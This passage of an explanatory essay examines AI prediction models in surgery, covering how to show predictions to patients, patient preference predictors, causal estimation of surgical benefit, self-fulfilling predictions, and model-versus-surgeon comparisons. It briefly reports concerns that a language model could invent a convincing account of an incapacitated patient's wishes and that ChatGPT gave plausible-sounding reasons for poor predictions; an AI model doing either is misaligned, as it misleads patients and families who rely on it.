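If the patient is to weigh the options, the prediction she sees should not already reflect someone else's weighing. In their October review, *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making*, Koliou, Kourtidis and colleagues (2026) say that the surgeon should first confirm that the model applies to the patient. The display should then give absolute frequencies over a stated period, show the uncertainty, and use the same outcomes for every option.

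For Carol, it might read: "Of 100 patients like you who had a new knee, about 32 had clearly improved a year later and 68 had not. The number who improved could be as low as 23 or as high as 41." Telling her instead that patients with poor mental health are 60% less likely to improve than others would sound alarming without giving her own chance. That figure is accurate for the invented hospital, where 32% of those patients improved, compared with 80% of the others.

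The period matters because a knee that still hurts after 30 days may be fine after a year. To use the same outcomes for every option, the display should also show how many similar patients improved within a year with exercise and tablets. The invented hospital has no such figure and should say so on the display, because leaving out exercise and tablets would make surgery look like the only treatment with results. Koliou and colleagues would include delayed treatment or no treatment whenever either is clinically reasonable, and would not present surgery as the default.

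They also warn against inferring a patient's values from demographic data, hiding value judgements in the order of the options, and designing the display to persuade. A language model can help explain a prediction, but it should keep the original probability and time period and never make up a number. Simplifying the text is also risky. In a Korean study of consent forms for liver surgery, a language model's edits made the forms easier to read, but reviewers rated their descriptions of risk lower.

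No display can be completely neutral, because someone has to choose which outcomes to predict. A model might count Ruth's operation as a success because her pain fell by the minimal clinically important difference, even if she still could not lift her husband. The surgeon should therefore ask what the patient hopes to do after the operation before deciding which predictions to show.

### Misreading and framing

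All this assumes that patients understand probabilities. If Carol thinks "32 in 100" means that the operation removes 32% of the pain, she will weigh the wrong thing. That is a good reason to check her understanding, but a weak one for taking the decision away from her if a better explanation would help. Koliou and colleagues cite a systematic review in which 11 of 13 interactive digital tools improved comprehension, as did all three methods in which clinicians tested patients' understanding or asked them to explain the information back. Effects on what patients remembered later were less consistent. Understanding a prediction also doesn't guarantee a better choice, and trials of decision aids have tested whether it leads to one.

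Framing is harder to deal with. "Sixty-eight in 100 improve" and "32 in 100 do not improve" describe the same result, but a patient may accept surgery after hearing the first and decline after hearing the second. If so, it's unclear which answer reflects her values. Giving her both figures should help. Framing is most likely to change the decision when a patient's threshold is close to the predicted chance of improvement. At 68%, David would decline surgery only if his threshold more than doubled, whereas Ruth would accept if hers fell by just over seven points. Elective surgery usually leaves time to wait, so a surgeon could ask patients like Ruth again on another day.

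Framing affects surgeons too, so giving them the decision would not remove the problem. Asking the patient only once would not remove it either. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review of preferences about end-of-life care, in which most people's wishes were stable but about 30% changed unpredictably. Preferences about knee surgery may be more or less stable than that, but a patient who agreed to surgery a year ago should get the chance to reconsider.

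### Patients who want the surgeon to choose

In its purest form, leaving the weighing to the patient is a "fact-provider model", the term used in *What Is Clinical Medicine?* (Blog of the APA, 2025). The physician supplies value-free information, and the patient applies her own values and chooses. Such models seemed promising when paternalism fell out of favour several decades ago, but they have since attracted many critics. One difficulty is that a frightened patient may not want to be given a percentage and left to decide alone.

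Giorgetti, Giorgetti and colleagues (2026), in *AI and shared decision-making*, describe "benevolent coaching", in which patients themselves seek firmer guidance from a sympathetic doctor. Their review also includes a study in which people who had undergone bowel surgery saw a predictive model as an adviser rather than a leader, and trusted surgeons to make the final decisions. That software was for use during an operation, when the patient is usually unconscious, so the study provides little evidence about who should decide beforehand.

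Asking the surgeon to decide is also a choice the patient is entitled to make, but the surgeon should then apply the patient's threshold as far as she can discover it. A surgeon who would accept a 68% chance for her own knee should still advise Ruth against the operation. Similarly, Carol could agree to follow a model's recommendation if she knew what threshold it used and could change her mind. That would be very different from a hospital imposing the recommendation on her.

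### Predicting what an incapacitated patient would want

A patient in a coma or with severe dementia can't set a threshold. Most people never write down their treatment wishes in advance, according to *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?*, a review of the arguments on both sides. In many countries a relative must then use substituted judgement, which *Paediatric Preference Prediction* describes as working out what the patient would have decided and acting on it. Relatives often guess wrongly, and many find the responsibility very stressful.

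In 2014 the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler formally proposed a patient preference predictor. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* describes how researchers would survey large numbers of people about hypothetical treatments, find how their answers vary with traits such as age, education and religion, and use the pattern to estimate an incapacitated patient's wishes. The method resembles phenotype-based prediction, except that it predicts what a patient wants rather than how she will fare.

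*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) reports the first patient preference predictor built with machine learning, using data from 1,811 people in a Swiss survey. *AI help in predicting the patient's will?*, a summary from the Technical University of Munich, says the model predicted what people over 50 would want after a cardiac arrest as well as their relatives did, or better. Its accuracy reached 70.6%. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many people wanted resuscitation, because if 70% did, guessing "yes" every time would be almost as accurate. A model that predicts views on resuscitation may also predict views on surgery poorly.

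Critics objected that such a system treats a patient as a typical member of a demographic group rather than respecting her own values. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, propose training a language model on the patient's own emails, health records and other data. They imagine it citing an email in which a patient called John wrote that he would never want to be kept alive unable to communicate, as a friend's father was after a stroke.

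Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, poses a dilemma for this proposal. John's family and doctors can read his email themselves, in full context, if it exists. Otherwise, the model will produce a plausible answer based at best on what people in general prefer. Earp and colleagues can answer the first objection, since software can search far more material than a relative could remember or read. The second is more troubling, because a convincing but invented account of a dying man's wishes could mislead a family that has nothing else to go on. Earp and colleagues regard a model's tendency to fall back on its general training as a technical problem that researchers must settle by experiment. They also stress that relatives can be wrong and that some patients have none.

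They discuss a more attractive use that other researchers suggested. The software could draft an advance directive while the patient is still able to make decisions, and she could correct and approve it. The final document would express her own decision rather than a guess about it.

Timing limits the use of all these tools in surgery. *Patient preference predictors revisited* argues that they must fit the clinical setting, and gives the example of severe brain injury, where doctors may have to decide quickly. A burst aneurysm would leave no time to gather the patient's emails. Koliou and colleagues say that AI must not delay urgent care, and note that UK guidance allows immediately necessary treatment when a patient lacks capacity and nobody can establish their wishes.

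### Demanding surgery and refusing AI

If patients do the weighing, may Carol insist on an operation that will probably disappoint her? Suppose her threshold is 25% and her predicted chance is 32%. By her own values, she should go ahead. A surgeon who refuses only because she herself would want at least a 50% chance is replacing Carol's threshold with her own.

The surgeon may have a better reason to decline, such as an active infection in Carol's knee that could ruin the new joint. Giorgetti and colleagues say that shared decision-making suits situations with two or more medically reasonable options, and a patient's values can't make an option medically reasonable. Carol's right to refuse an operation is also stronger than any right to have one, because surgery requires someone else to act and may use operating time that other patients need. But a surgeon could call an operation "not medically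 reasonable" when it only fails to meet her own threshold. A surgeon who declines should therefore tell Carol exactly what harm she expects and offer a referral to a colleague.

Carol might instead want no AI involved in her care. Gerdes cites surveys in which people wanted human oversight and accountability for medical AI, but that is different from wanting no AI. In a randomised British study described by Koliou and colleagues, participants read about a consent discussion. When AI supported the discussion, 87.6% judged the consent valid, but satisfaction was only 59.5%, compared with over 93% when the same exchange was attributed to a junior doctor or a surgeon.

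If the prediction is only advisory, a hospital can easily let Carol refuse it, because the surgeon can advise her without it, as she would have done before the model existed. The surgeon should explain what information Carol would be giving up, and should ask her before running the model, since a 32% prediction is hard to forget once seen.

Refusal is harder to accommodate when predictions direct decisions. A hospital that used predictions to set a default could give Carol an ordinary appointment with a surgeon if she refused one. But a liver patient who refused to be scored would still need a place in the queue, and if unscored patients had better odds than those with low scores, every patient with a low score would have a reason to refuse too.

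## Whether a predicted outcome shows who benefits from surgery

In the invented hospital, the model's prediction for Carol is 32%, the share of similar patients who had clearly improved a year after a knee replacement. But some of those patients might have improved with exercise and tablets alone, so the figure does not show how many the operation helped.

### Outcome and benefit

Statisticians write Y₁ for a patient's outcome with surgery and Y₀ for the same patient's outcome without it. Here Y is 1 if the patient clearly improves and 0 if she does not. X stands for her recorded traits, such as age and mental-health score. The benefit of surgery for patients with those traits is:

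benefit = E[Y₁ − Y₀ | X]

A patient either has the operation or does not, so nobody can observe both her outcome with surgery, Y₁, and her outcome without it, Y₀. An outcome model estimates only E[Y₁ | X], the average outcome with surgery among patients with characteristics X.

Suppose Peter has a 68% chance of improving with surgery and a 30% chance without it, while Nadia has an 85% chance with surgery and a 75% chance without it. A hospital that ranked them by predicted outcome would operate on Nadia first, but surgery adds 38 percentage points to Peter's chance and only 10 to hers. If the hospital had 100 patients like each of them and time for 100 operations, 115 people would improve if it operated on the patients like Nadia (85 + 30), compared with 143 if it operated on the patients like Peter (68 + 75).

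Nadia might not want the operation anyway. The threshold formula assumed that nobody improves without surgery, so an 85% chance of success would justify operating on anyone who considers failure as bad as success is good. If Nadia values success at 1 and failure at −1, her expected value is 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.70 with surgery and 0.75 if she leaves her knee alone.

Real predictions could mislead in the same way. In Cleveland Clinic's knee study, 77.3% of patients with Carol's pattern found their knee acceptable after a year, compared with 89.1% of those who had started with better scores. If 10% of patients like Carol and 40% of the others would have found their knee acceptable without surgery, surgery would have added 67 percentage points for patients like Carol and 49 for the others. The patients with the worse predicted outcome would have gained more.

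A predicted outcome sets an upper limit on the benefit. If 32% of patients improve with surgery, surgery cannot have added more than 32 percentage points, and it added that much only if none of them would have improved without it. A very low prediction can therefore be a good reason not to operate, but a high one is not enough to justify operating. Nearly everyone with a burst aneurysm dies without an operation, so predicted survival with one is close to the benefit. The Transplant Benefit Score estimates the benefit by subtracting expected survival without a transplant from expected survival with one.

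### Data from operated patients only

Most surgical models learn from records of operations, which show how patients fared with surgery (Y₁) but not how they would have fared without it (Y₀). Mooney, the Virginia neurosurgeon, told Becker's that "right now, all the databases are surgical patients." He wants researchers to follow people who have physiotherapy or other treatment instead of surgery, so that a surgeon could tell a patient how similar people fared with and without an operation.

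The same gap exists outside spine surgery. Van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues (2024), in *The risks of risk assessment*, cite a review of 58 studies that built models for patients on ECMO, a machine that takes over the work of the heart and lungs. All 58 used only patients who had received ECMO, although the stated main aim of 11 was to help doctors decide whether to start it. Van Geloven and colleagues make the same objection to using EuroSCORE to decide whether to go ahead with heart surgery.

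Slipped discs show why data on patients who don't have surgery matter. *External validation of a prediction model for disability and pain* tested a Norwegian model of disc surgery on patients in the Swedish and Danish spine registries. One measure of success was a fall of at least 22 points on a 100-point disability scale within a year. But people with slipped discs often recover without surgery. *Crucial trials in neurosurgery* describes SPORT, an American study in which 743 patients chose between an operation and other care. Both groups improved substantially, though the surgical patients improved more, from six weeks until at least two years afterwards. Some of the patients a registry records as successes would therefore probably have recovered anyway.

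SPORT also shows that Mooney's "all" is an exaggeration. But its patients chose their treatment, and those who chose surgery may have differed from the rest in ways that affected their recovery.

For the same reason, a developer cannot solve the problem just by adding patients who had no surgery and a yes-or-no entry for surgery. Van Geloven and colleagues illustrate this with a New Zealand model of heart disease and stroke, built from the records of more than 400,000 people. For one woman who smokes and takes blood-pressure tablets, the model predicts an 11% risk over five years. Changing the entry to "no tablets" lowers the prediction to 8%. The tablets are very unlikely to cause the extra risk. Doctors had prescribed them to people who were already at higher risk, partly because of earlier high blood pressure that the model left out.

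Leaving treatment out of the model can be just as misleading. An older pneumonia model rated patients with asthma as unlikely to die, and its developers had hoped doctors could treat low-risk patients at home. But patients with asthma had done well because hospitals gave them intensive care. Sending them home would have removed the treatment that kept their risk low.

### Randomised trials

A trial that assigns patients to surgery or other care at random is the most reliable way to estimate the benefit of surgery. Because assignment is random, outcomes in the non-surgical group show, on average, how the surgical group would have done without the operation. The comparison requires most patients to keep to their assigned treatment. If many in the non-surgical group have the operation later, the groups become more alike and the trial underestimates the benefit. Patients also know whether they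 have had surgery, which may affect how they score their pain.

The simplest way to find out who benefits is to compare the two arms of a trial within subgroups. This needs far more patients than estimating an outcome does. Suppose a trial included 100 patients like Carol, and 16 of the 50 assigned to a knee replacement improved (32%), compared with 10 of the 50 assigned to exercise (20%). The estimated benefit is 12 points, and its margin of error is:

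margin = 1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁) / n₁ + p₀(1 − p₀) / n₀]

Here p₁ and p₀ are the shares of patients who improved in each arm, and n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of patients. The margin is 17 points, so the benefit could be anywhere from −5 to 29 points. Reducing the margin to 5 points would take about 580 patients like Carol in each arm.

Researchers can instead combine the traits into a single predicted risk, divide the patients into a few risk bands, and compare the trial arms within each band. An operation that halves everyone's risk of a heart attack lowers a 40% risk by 20 percentage points but a 4% risk by only two. But a frail patient may face high risk from both the disease and the operation, so benefit doesn't always rise with risk. In the trial of heart bypass surgery described earlier, patients with the highest-risk phenotype had no clear extra gain from the operation.

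Trials also exclude many of the people surgeons see. *Assessing the properties of patient-specific treatment effect estimates from causal forest algorithms* argues that trials' entry criteria are too restrictive to produce suitable evidence for many patients. For example, a knee trial that excluded people with poor mental health would not include anyone like Carol.

### Comparing patients whom surgeons chose

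Ordinary hospital records cover a wider range of patients, but surgeons had reasons for operating on some and not others. In a hypothetical group of 400 knee patients, half are keen to do their rehabilitation exercises and half are reluctant. Surgery raises the chance of improvement by 20 percentage points in both halves, but surgeons prefer to operate on keen patients.

| Patients | Operated | Of whom improved | Not operated | Of whom improved |
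|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keen | 150 | 120 (80%) | 50 | 30 (60%) |
| Reluctant | 50 | 25 (50%) | 150 | 45 (30%) |
| All | 200 | 145 (72.5%) | 200 | 75 (37.5%) |

A direct comparison of operated and unoperated patients shows a benefit of 35 points, but the true benefit is 20. The other 15 points come from how surgeons chose which patients to operate on.

If the records include keenness, researchers can correct for it. In matching, they pair each operated patient with a similar unoperated one, so they compare keen patients only with other keen patients. In inverse probability weighting, they weight each patient by one divided by the probability of the treatment that patient received. A keen patient has a 75% chance of surgery, so a keen patient who had surgery counts as 1.33 people and one who did not counts as four. After weighting, 65% of the operated patients and 45% of the others improved,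 and the difference of 20 percentage points is the true effect of surgery.

Both methods depend on three assumptions, which *Causal Machine Learning Is Not a Panacea* (2026) sets out in a guide for health researchers. The most important is that no unrecorded factor influenced both who had surgery and how patients fared. Among patients with the same recorded traits (X), whether they had surgery (T) must be unrelated to how they would have fared with it (Y₁) or without it (Y₀), written (Y₁, Y₀) ⊥ T | X. If nobody had recorded keenness, the estimated benefit would be 35 points, and no calculation using the records could reveal the error.

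Another assumption is overlap, meaning that patients of every kind sometimes have surgery and sometimes don't. If surgeons never operate on people with severe heart failure, the data cannot show what surgery would do for them. The guide also requires that the treatment be the same for everyone and that one patient's treatment not affect another's outcome. Surgery is less likely than a tablet to meet the first requirement, because a knee replacement by an expert may differ from one by a beginner.

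Surgeons often decide whether to operate for reasons that the data do not record. The Swedish and Danish spine registries did not record the severity of a patient's muscle weakness, which can be a strong reason to operate on a slipped disc. *Causal Forests Versus Inverse Probability of Treatment Weighting* notes that surgeons' expertise and hospitals' policies also influence who has an operation. If the best surgeons are also the most willing to operate, surgery will look more effective than it is when an average surgeon operates.

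Adding every available variable is not a reliable fix, because some variables are effects of the factor being studied. Van Geloven and colleagues describe a model of COVID-19 deaths, based on more than 17 million British adults, in which smokers appeared to be at lower risk. The model had also adjusted for lung disease, which smoking causes, and this adjustment hid part of smoking's harm. The developers had warned against interpreting the result as causal, but it almost led France to leave smokers out of its policies for shielding vulnerable people.

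When surgeons' reasons for operating aren't recorded, researchers can sometimes compare areas where surgeons operate at different rates. *Assessing the ability of an instrumental variable causal forest algorithm* did this for early surgery after a shoulder fracture. Patients who had early surgery were less likely to have a good outcome than those who didn't, but good outcomes were more common in areas where surgeons operated more often. One plausible explanation is that surgeons operated on the worst fractures, which made surgery look bad in the comparison of individual patients. Bad outcomes were also more common in the areas with more surgery, so the operation may have helped some patients and harmed others.

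This approach assumes that patients in areas with more surgery are otherwise similar to patients elsewhere and receive similar care, which is doubtful if those areas are also richer or have better hospitals. It is most informative about patients who would have surgery in one area but not in another. That is useful for deciding who should make the choice, because these are the patients surgeons disagree about.

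### Causal machine learning

Causal machine learning estimates how the benefit of treatment varies with many traits at once. A simple version trains one model on operated patients and another on unoperated patients, then subtracts one prediction from the other for each new patient. A causal forest combines many decision trees, each of which splits patients into groups that respond differently to treatment. *The High-benefit Approach* gives a simplified example of one tree, in which a treatment reduces adverse events by 3 points among women over 65 but may increase them by 2 points among men with lower blood pressure.

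With these methods, researchers don't have to choose the subgroups beforehand, but they still need the three assumptions. The methods can also produce implausible patterns. *Concomitant acromioplasty is associated with enhanced structural healing* used a causal forest to estimate which patients benefit from having bone shaved off the shoulder blade during a tendon repair. When patients were grouped into quarters by shoulder angle, from smallest to largest, the estimated benefits were 2.4, 5.8, −1.3 and 13.8 points. The large benefit in the last group may be real, but biological effects rarely reverse direction and then jump, so some of this variation is probably noise. The study also compared two operations, so it cannot show who would do better without surgery.

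Tamo, Chouhan and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Machine Learning for Surgical Interventions*, went further and tried to estimate the benefit of spinal surgery for individual patients. Their method, X-MultiTask, works in three steps:

1. A neural network predicts each patient's outcome under both treatments. Some of its layers learn from all the patients, and others specialise in one treatment. Inverse probability weights correct for the recorded reasons behind the choice of treatment.
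2. For each patient, the method subtracts the predicted outcome under the treatment not received from the real outcome, or the reverse, so that the result always estimates Y₁ − Y₀.
3. A second network learns to predict these differences from the patients' traits.

For example, if Peter has surgery and improves, his outcome is 1. The network predicts a 30% chance that he would have improved without surgery, so his difference is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. A similar patient who does not improve after surgery has a difference of −0.3. If 68% of such patients improve, the average difference is 0.68 × 0.7 − 0.32 × 0.3 = 0.38, the same 38 points as before. This average is only as accurate as the predicted 30%.

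Tamo and colleagues applied the method to two sets of patients. The first set, from a public database, had more than 10,000 variables on 1,017 people who had a spinal fusion. They asked whether operating from the front or the back caused fewer complications. The second set was 368 adolescents with scoliosis from two Shriners Children's hospitals in the United States. Here they asked whether a fusion improved the patients' answers to a questionnaire about daily life. X-MultiTask predicted that surgery would improve function for 71.4% of the adolescents, mental health for 97.3% and satisfaction for 94.6%.

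The scoliosis paper describes all 368 patients as having undergone spinal fusion, yet it compares fusion with no surgery. It does not say how many patients went without surgery or where their results came from. Until that is clear, these percentages are not evidence of who benefits from fusion.

### What the accuracy scores cannot verify

X-MultiTask predicted complications moderately well, with an average AUROC of 0.84 for operations from the front and 0.77 for those from the back. But these figures measure how well it predicted Y₁ and Y₀ separately, each in the patients who received the corresponding treatment, not how well it predicted the difference between them in any one patient.

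Tamo and colleagues tested X-MultiTask's estimates of the treatment effect against a substitute for the true effect. For each patient, they found the most similar person in each treatment group and subtracted one person's outcome from the other's. On the public data, X-MultiTask's average squared error was 0.2778, almost the same as the best older method's 0.2783. In the abstract, they also claim the smallest error in the average effect, 0.0763, but their results show a smaller error, 0.0579, for another method.

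More fundamentally, the substitute shares any bias in the data. Suppose that, for the invented group of 400, the hospital did not record keenness and the patients were alike in every recorded trait. Comparing similar patients would then give an average benefit of 35 points. Against that figure, a model that estimated 35 would have no error in the average effect, while one that correctly estimated 20 would seem to be off by 15 points. A better score therefore cannot show that a model's estimates are free of bias from surgeons' choices. Tamo and colleagues acknowledge that unrecorded reasons remain a concern and that their predictions are not definitive clinical evidence.

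Randomised trials allow a fairer test, because the surgeon's or doctor's choice plays no part in who gets the treatment. Researchers can group patients by predicted benefit and check whether the treatment helped more in the groups with higher predicted benefit. Chen, Aebersold and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning methods for estimating personalized treatment effects*, tested 17 methods this way on two trials of aspirin after a stroke, with about 40,000 patients in total. They trained the methods on part of the data and tested them on the rest, and also trained them on one trial and tested them on the other. None of the methods was consistently reliable. Differences in benefit that appeared in the training patients did not hold up in new patients, even within the same trial.

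The result may be too pessimistic for surgery. Aspirin prevented death or dependency in only about 13 of every 1,000 patients, so there was little benefit that could vary between patients. An operation that greatly helps some patients and does nothing for others should leave a clearer pattern in the data. But each stroke trial had about 20,000 patients and no bias from doctors' choices, while the scoliosis study had 368 patients and probably a good deal of such bias. For now, estimates of individual benefit based on surgical records are best treated as ideas to test in trials, as *Causal Machine Learning Is Not a Panacea* also recommends.

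### Predictions that make themselves true

Watching patients' results can fail to reveal a bad model when the hospital uses that model to decide who has surgery. In the invented hospital, 240 of 300 knee patients with good mental health improved after surgery (80%), as did 32 of 100 with poor mental health. Suppose that only 12 of those 100 would have improved without surgery. The hospital adopts a rule that refuses surgery to anyone whose predicted chance of improving with it is below 50%. Among the next 400 patients, all 100 with poor mental health go without surgery, and 12 of them improve instead of 32.

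Because of the rule, 20 people who would have improved did not, but the model looks better than before. It predicted that these patients would do badly, and they did. Its AUROC across all 400 patients rises from 0.71 to 0.77 because the gap between the two groups has widened.

Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues prove that this is a general danger in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2025). Their example is radiotherapy for people with end-stage cancer. To spare patients needless side effects, a hospital treats only those whom a model expects to live longest. These patients have slow-growing tumours, but fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy. The hospital therefore treats patients who gain nothing and refuses those who would have benefited. The refused patients' early deaths then seem to confirm the model's predictions.

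The proof covers a simple case in which doctors previously treated everyone or no one, and a new model divides patients by a single yes-or-no trait. If a hospital used to treat everyone, now treats only those with good predictions, and the treatment helps every group at least a little, the AUROC cannot fall, because patients with good predictions fare the same as before and those with bad predictions fare the same or worse. This is true however accurate the model was, so testing it in other hospitals beforehand does not prevent it. The proof does not account for the fact that real surgeons have always been selective, but the mechanism requires only that a hospital withdraw useful treatment from people who were already expected to do worse.

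Calibration is more useful than the AUROC in this situation. The model predicted that 32% of the patients with poor mental health would improve, but only 12% did. Van Amsterdam and colleagues show that, in their simple case, a model can stay perfectly calibrated after a hospital starts using it only if it changes nobody's treatment, or changes treatment only for patients to whom it makes no difference. A loss of calibration is therefore a reason to find out whose treatment changed and whether those patients did better or worse.

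Hospitals often respond to poor calibration by updating the model, which can make matters worse. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical model that gives patients with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant a 9% chance of survival. Their hospital offers ECMO only to patients with at least a 10% chance, so these patients do not get it, and they die. When the developers retrain the model on the new records, the predicted chance falls to 0%. The hospital would not find out if ECMO had meanwhile improved enough to save some of these patients.

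The harm could be even harder to see in a surgical registry, which would have no record of the patients who were refused surgery. In the knee example, the hospital would see its success rate rise from 68% to 80%, even though fewer people would have improved overall.

The original records may also reflect poor treatment. Mooney warns that if disadvantaged patients had worse results in the past, a model could mark similar people as bad candidates for surgery. If those patients had worse results because they got less rehabilitation, for example, it would be better to provide more rehabilitation.

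A model can also appear less accurate because surgeons used its predictions to help patients. If Carol's surgeon responded to her 32% prediction by arranging treatment for depression before the operation, and most patients like her then improved, the model's predictions would seem too pessimistic. A hospital that judged the model by accuracy alone might stop using it even though it was useful.

To tell these cases apart, a hospital has to compare patients' outcomes with and without the model. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend randomly choosing which clinicians can use it. Balcarcel and colleagues agree that such trials are the best test, but warn that they can take years and that the model may be out of date by then. A hospital that restricts surgery in the meantime should at least keep following the patients it turns away. It could also randomly assign willing patients near the cut-off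 to surgery or other care, since these are the patients it has least reason to be sure about refusing.

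## Whether models judge surgical patients better than surgeons do

A model that predicts outcomes but not the benefit of surgery could still improve decisions if it predicts those outcomes better than surgeons do. To test whether it does, researchers collect predictions from surgeons and a model for the same patients and compare both with the results. Most of these comparisons concern deaths and complications. One from 2026 concerns whether patients felt better after sinus surgery, which is closer to Carol's question about her knee.

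### Predicting who improves after sinus surgery

Chronic rhinosinusitis is an inflammation of the nose and sinuses that lasts at least three months. Surgeons may operate if sprays, steroids and antibiotics don't help enough. *Machine Learning Based Prediction of Surgical Outcomes in Chronic Rhinosinusitis* (Chowdhury, D'Souza and colleagues, 2026) studied 524 people who had surgery for it at six specialist centres. Before surgery and six months afterwards, the patients filled in the SNOT-22, a symptom questionnaire scored from 0 to 110, where higher scores are worse. The team counted a fall of at least 8.9 points, the minimal clinically important difference, as success. They trained several models on 419 of the patients, using about 30 facts known before surgery, and tested them on the other 105.

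The researchers' preferred model, a small neural network, predicted the outcome correctly for 89 of the 105 patients (85%), as did an ordinary logistic regression. But 85 of the patients (81%) improved, so predicting success for everyone would have been correct for four fewer patients than either model.

A clinic would want the network to flag the 20 patients who did not improve. It flagged nine of them, along with five patients who did improve. Refusing surgery to all 14 would have spared nine people a disappointing operation and denied five a successful one. Flagged patients still had a 36% chance of success, so by the threshold formula, any who valued success at more than 1.8 times the harm of failure should have gone ahead.

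Even these figures may overstate the network's performance, because the team chose it over the other models after comparing them on the same 105 patients. Missing questionnaires are another problem, because 217 of the 604 surgical patients in the larger of the two source groups did not return after six months, and they may have fared differently from those who did.

### Six surgeons and 30 patients

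The team then showed 30 of the test cases to six specialist sinus surgeons, who saw the same table of facts as the network. The network was right about 24 patients (80%). The surgeons each got 20 to 25 right, with an average of 75.6%. One surgeon beat the network and another equalled it.

Thirty cases are too few to separate 80% from 75.6%. Wilson's formula for a 95% interval, which suits small samples better than the simple margin of error, is:

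interval = [p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

The network judged 24 of 30 patients correctly, an accuracy of 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 63% to 90%. Its lead over the average surgeon was just over one patient.

Since 23 of the 30 patients improved, predicting success every time would have been right 76.7% of the time, slightly more than the surgeons' average. Of the seven patients who did not improve, each surgeon identified only one to three, while the network identified four.

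The surgeons were at a disadvantage because they could not talk to the patients or examine them, and because surgeons had already accepted all of these people for an operation, which had probably removed the most obvious poor candidates. But all six surgeons were experts who had taken part in the original research, and Chowdhury and colleagues do not know how ordinary specialists would compare. The comparison seems to be a draw, with weak evidence that surgeons are too optimistic about the patients they choose.

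### Language models on the same patients

*Who Benefits From Sinus Surgery?* (Chowdhury, Mukhopadhyay and colleagues, 2026), a companion study, gave the 105 test cases to general-purpose language models and the medical chatbot MedGPT. The network had an AUROC of 0.66, and the others ranged from 0.36 to 0.63. The table includes the best and worst of them, along with two simpler methods.

| Method | Accuracy | AUROC | Found, of 20 who did not improve | Wrongly flagged, of 85 who improved |
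|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict success for everyone | 81% | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Neural network | 85% | 0.66 | 9 | 5 |
| Logistic regression | 85% | not given | 6 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84% | 0.63 | 6 | 3 |
| ChatGPT 5 | 79% | 0.58 | 5 | 7 |
| MedGPT-5 | 80% | 0.49 | 0 | 1 |
| Perplexity Sonar | 59% | 0.36 | 0 | 23 |

MedGPT was 80% accurate, but accuracy can mean little when most patients improve. It recommended surgery for everyone except one person, who then did well. According to the companion paper, accuracy is not a fair measure here. Only 20 patients did not improve, so the network's small lead over Claude could be chance. Newer models have since replaced those tested in October 2025.

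When the team also asked ChatGPT for its reasoning, it described starting with an expected improvement of 45% of the patient's symptom score, then multiplying by a factor for each complication in their history. Someone who scored 50 and had average scans would start with 22.5 points. Depression and fibromyalgia, at 0.7 each, would reduce that to 11 points, and smoking, at 0.85, to 9.4. An earlier sinus operation, also at 0.85, would bring it down to 8, and ChatGPT would advise against surgery. Expert clinicians thought this resembled their own reasoning. Giving ChatGPT extracts from guidelines did not improve its predictions, probably because the extracts repeated general rules it had already learned.

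Chowdhury and colleagues propose using the trained network for "primary triage of surgical candidacy", with a language model to explain its predictions. The evidence is too weak to support using it for triage, because an AUROC of 0.66 is closer to guessing than to perfect ranking. The explanations could also make a wrong prediction more convincing to a patient, since ChatGPT's reasons sounded sensible even though its predictions were poor.

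### Predicting deaths and complications

There is much more evidence on risk. Yang, Mullan and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive accuracy of surgeon gestalt for adverse postoperative outcomes*, reviewed 34 studies of surgeons' own predictions, covering 33,657 patients. Surgeons ranked patients by their risk of death reasonably well, with AUROCs from 0.70 to 0.90. In all nine studies where surgeons predicted deaths directly, at least one scoring tool did better, but the average gain in AUROC where tools did better was only 0.05. One of the nine studies tested many tools, which made it more likely that at least one would outperform the surgeons.

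Results for complications were less consistent. Tools ranked patients better than surgeons did in five studies and worse in two. According to the review, none of these differences was statistically significant, which is odd because the 95% intervals in one study didn't overlap (0.62 to 0.78 for surgeons and 0.80 to 0.85 for the NSQIP calculator).

Surgeons usually predicted too many deaths within 30 days. In a study of 181 heart patients, they predicted about twice as many deaths as occurred in that period, but only 9% more than occurred within 180 days. Nobody had told these surgeons which period to consider, and they may have been thinking about whether the patient would recover. A patient deciding on surgery would probably care more about recovering than about surviving the first 30 days.

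POTTER is a machine-learning calculator for emergency surgery in which each answer determines the next question. In a 2023 comparison described by Yang and colleagues, four surgeons estimated the risk of death for 150 patients from written summaries. POTTER's AUROC was 0.88 and the surgeons' was 0.84. The difference in calibration was much larger. About 17% of the patients died, which POTTER predicted almost exactly, while the surgeons' estimates averaged about 37%. A surgeon who overestimates the risk this much might talk a patient out of a worthwhile operation. But these surgeons never saw the patients, so they could not use the impressions doctors form at the bedside.

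The makers of MySurgeryRisk, the University of Florida system described earlier, tested it against surgeons in 2022. In *Performance of a Machine Learning Algorithm Using Electronic Health Record Data*, surgeons assessed 193 cases before seeing the algorithm's predictions. Their AUROC was 0.92 for wound complications and long stays in intensive care, but only 0.60 for blood clots in the veins, which the algorithm predicted significantly better. Some of the same researchers now say the study showed the algorithm matching surgeons' accuracy. Loftus and colleagues say surgeons would have a moral duty to use machine learning if it were consistently superior, a standard that matching surgeons does not meet.

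Ren, Adiyeke and colleagues (2026) describe the latest version in *MySurgeryRisk Model Predictions of Postoperative Complications and Mortality*. It uses records from 14 institutions in Florida, and its AUROCs on 97,532 later operations were an impressive 0.92 to 0.95. At the cut-off the team used, the model flagged 91% of the patients who died in hospital. But fewer than 1% of all patients died in hospital, so only about 4% of those flagged died. Refusing surgery to everyone flagged would turn away about 24 people who would have survived for each one who would have died. Ren and colleagues sensibly propose using the flag to arrange extra help before the operation, such as nutritional support, where a false alarm does little harm.

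### Few tests outside the home hospital

A model that performs well on its developers' patients can perform badly on others. External validation tests it on patients from institutions that did not supply the training data. In a prospective test, the model makes predictions about new patients before their outcomes are known, so the developers cannot adjust it to fit those outcomes.

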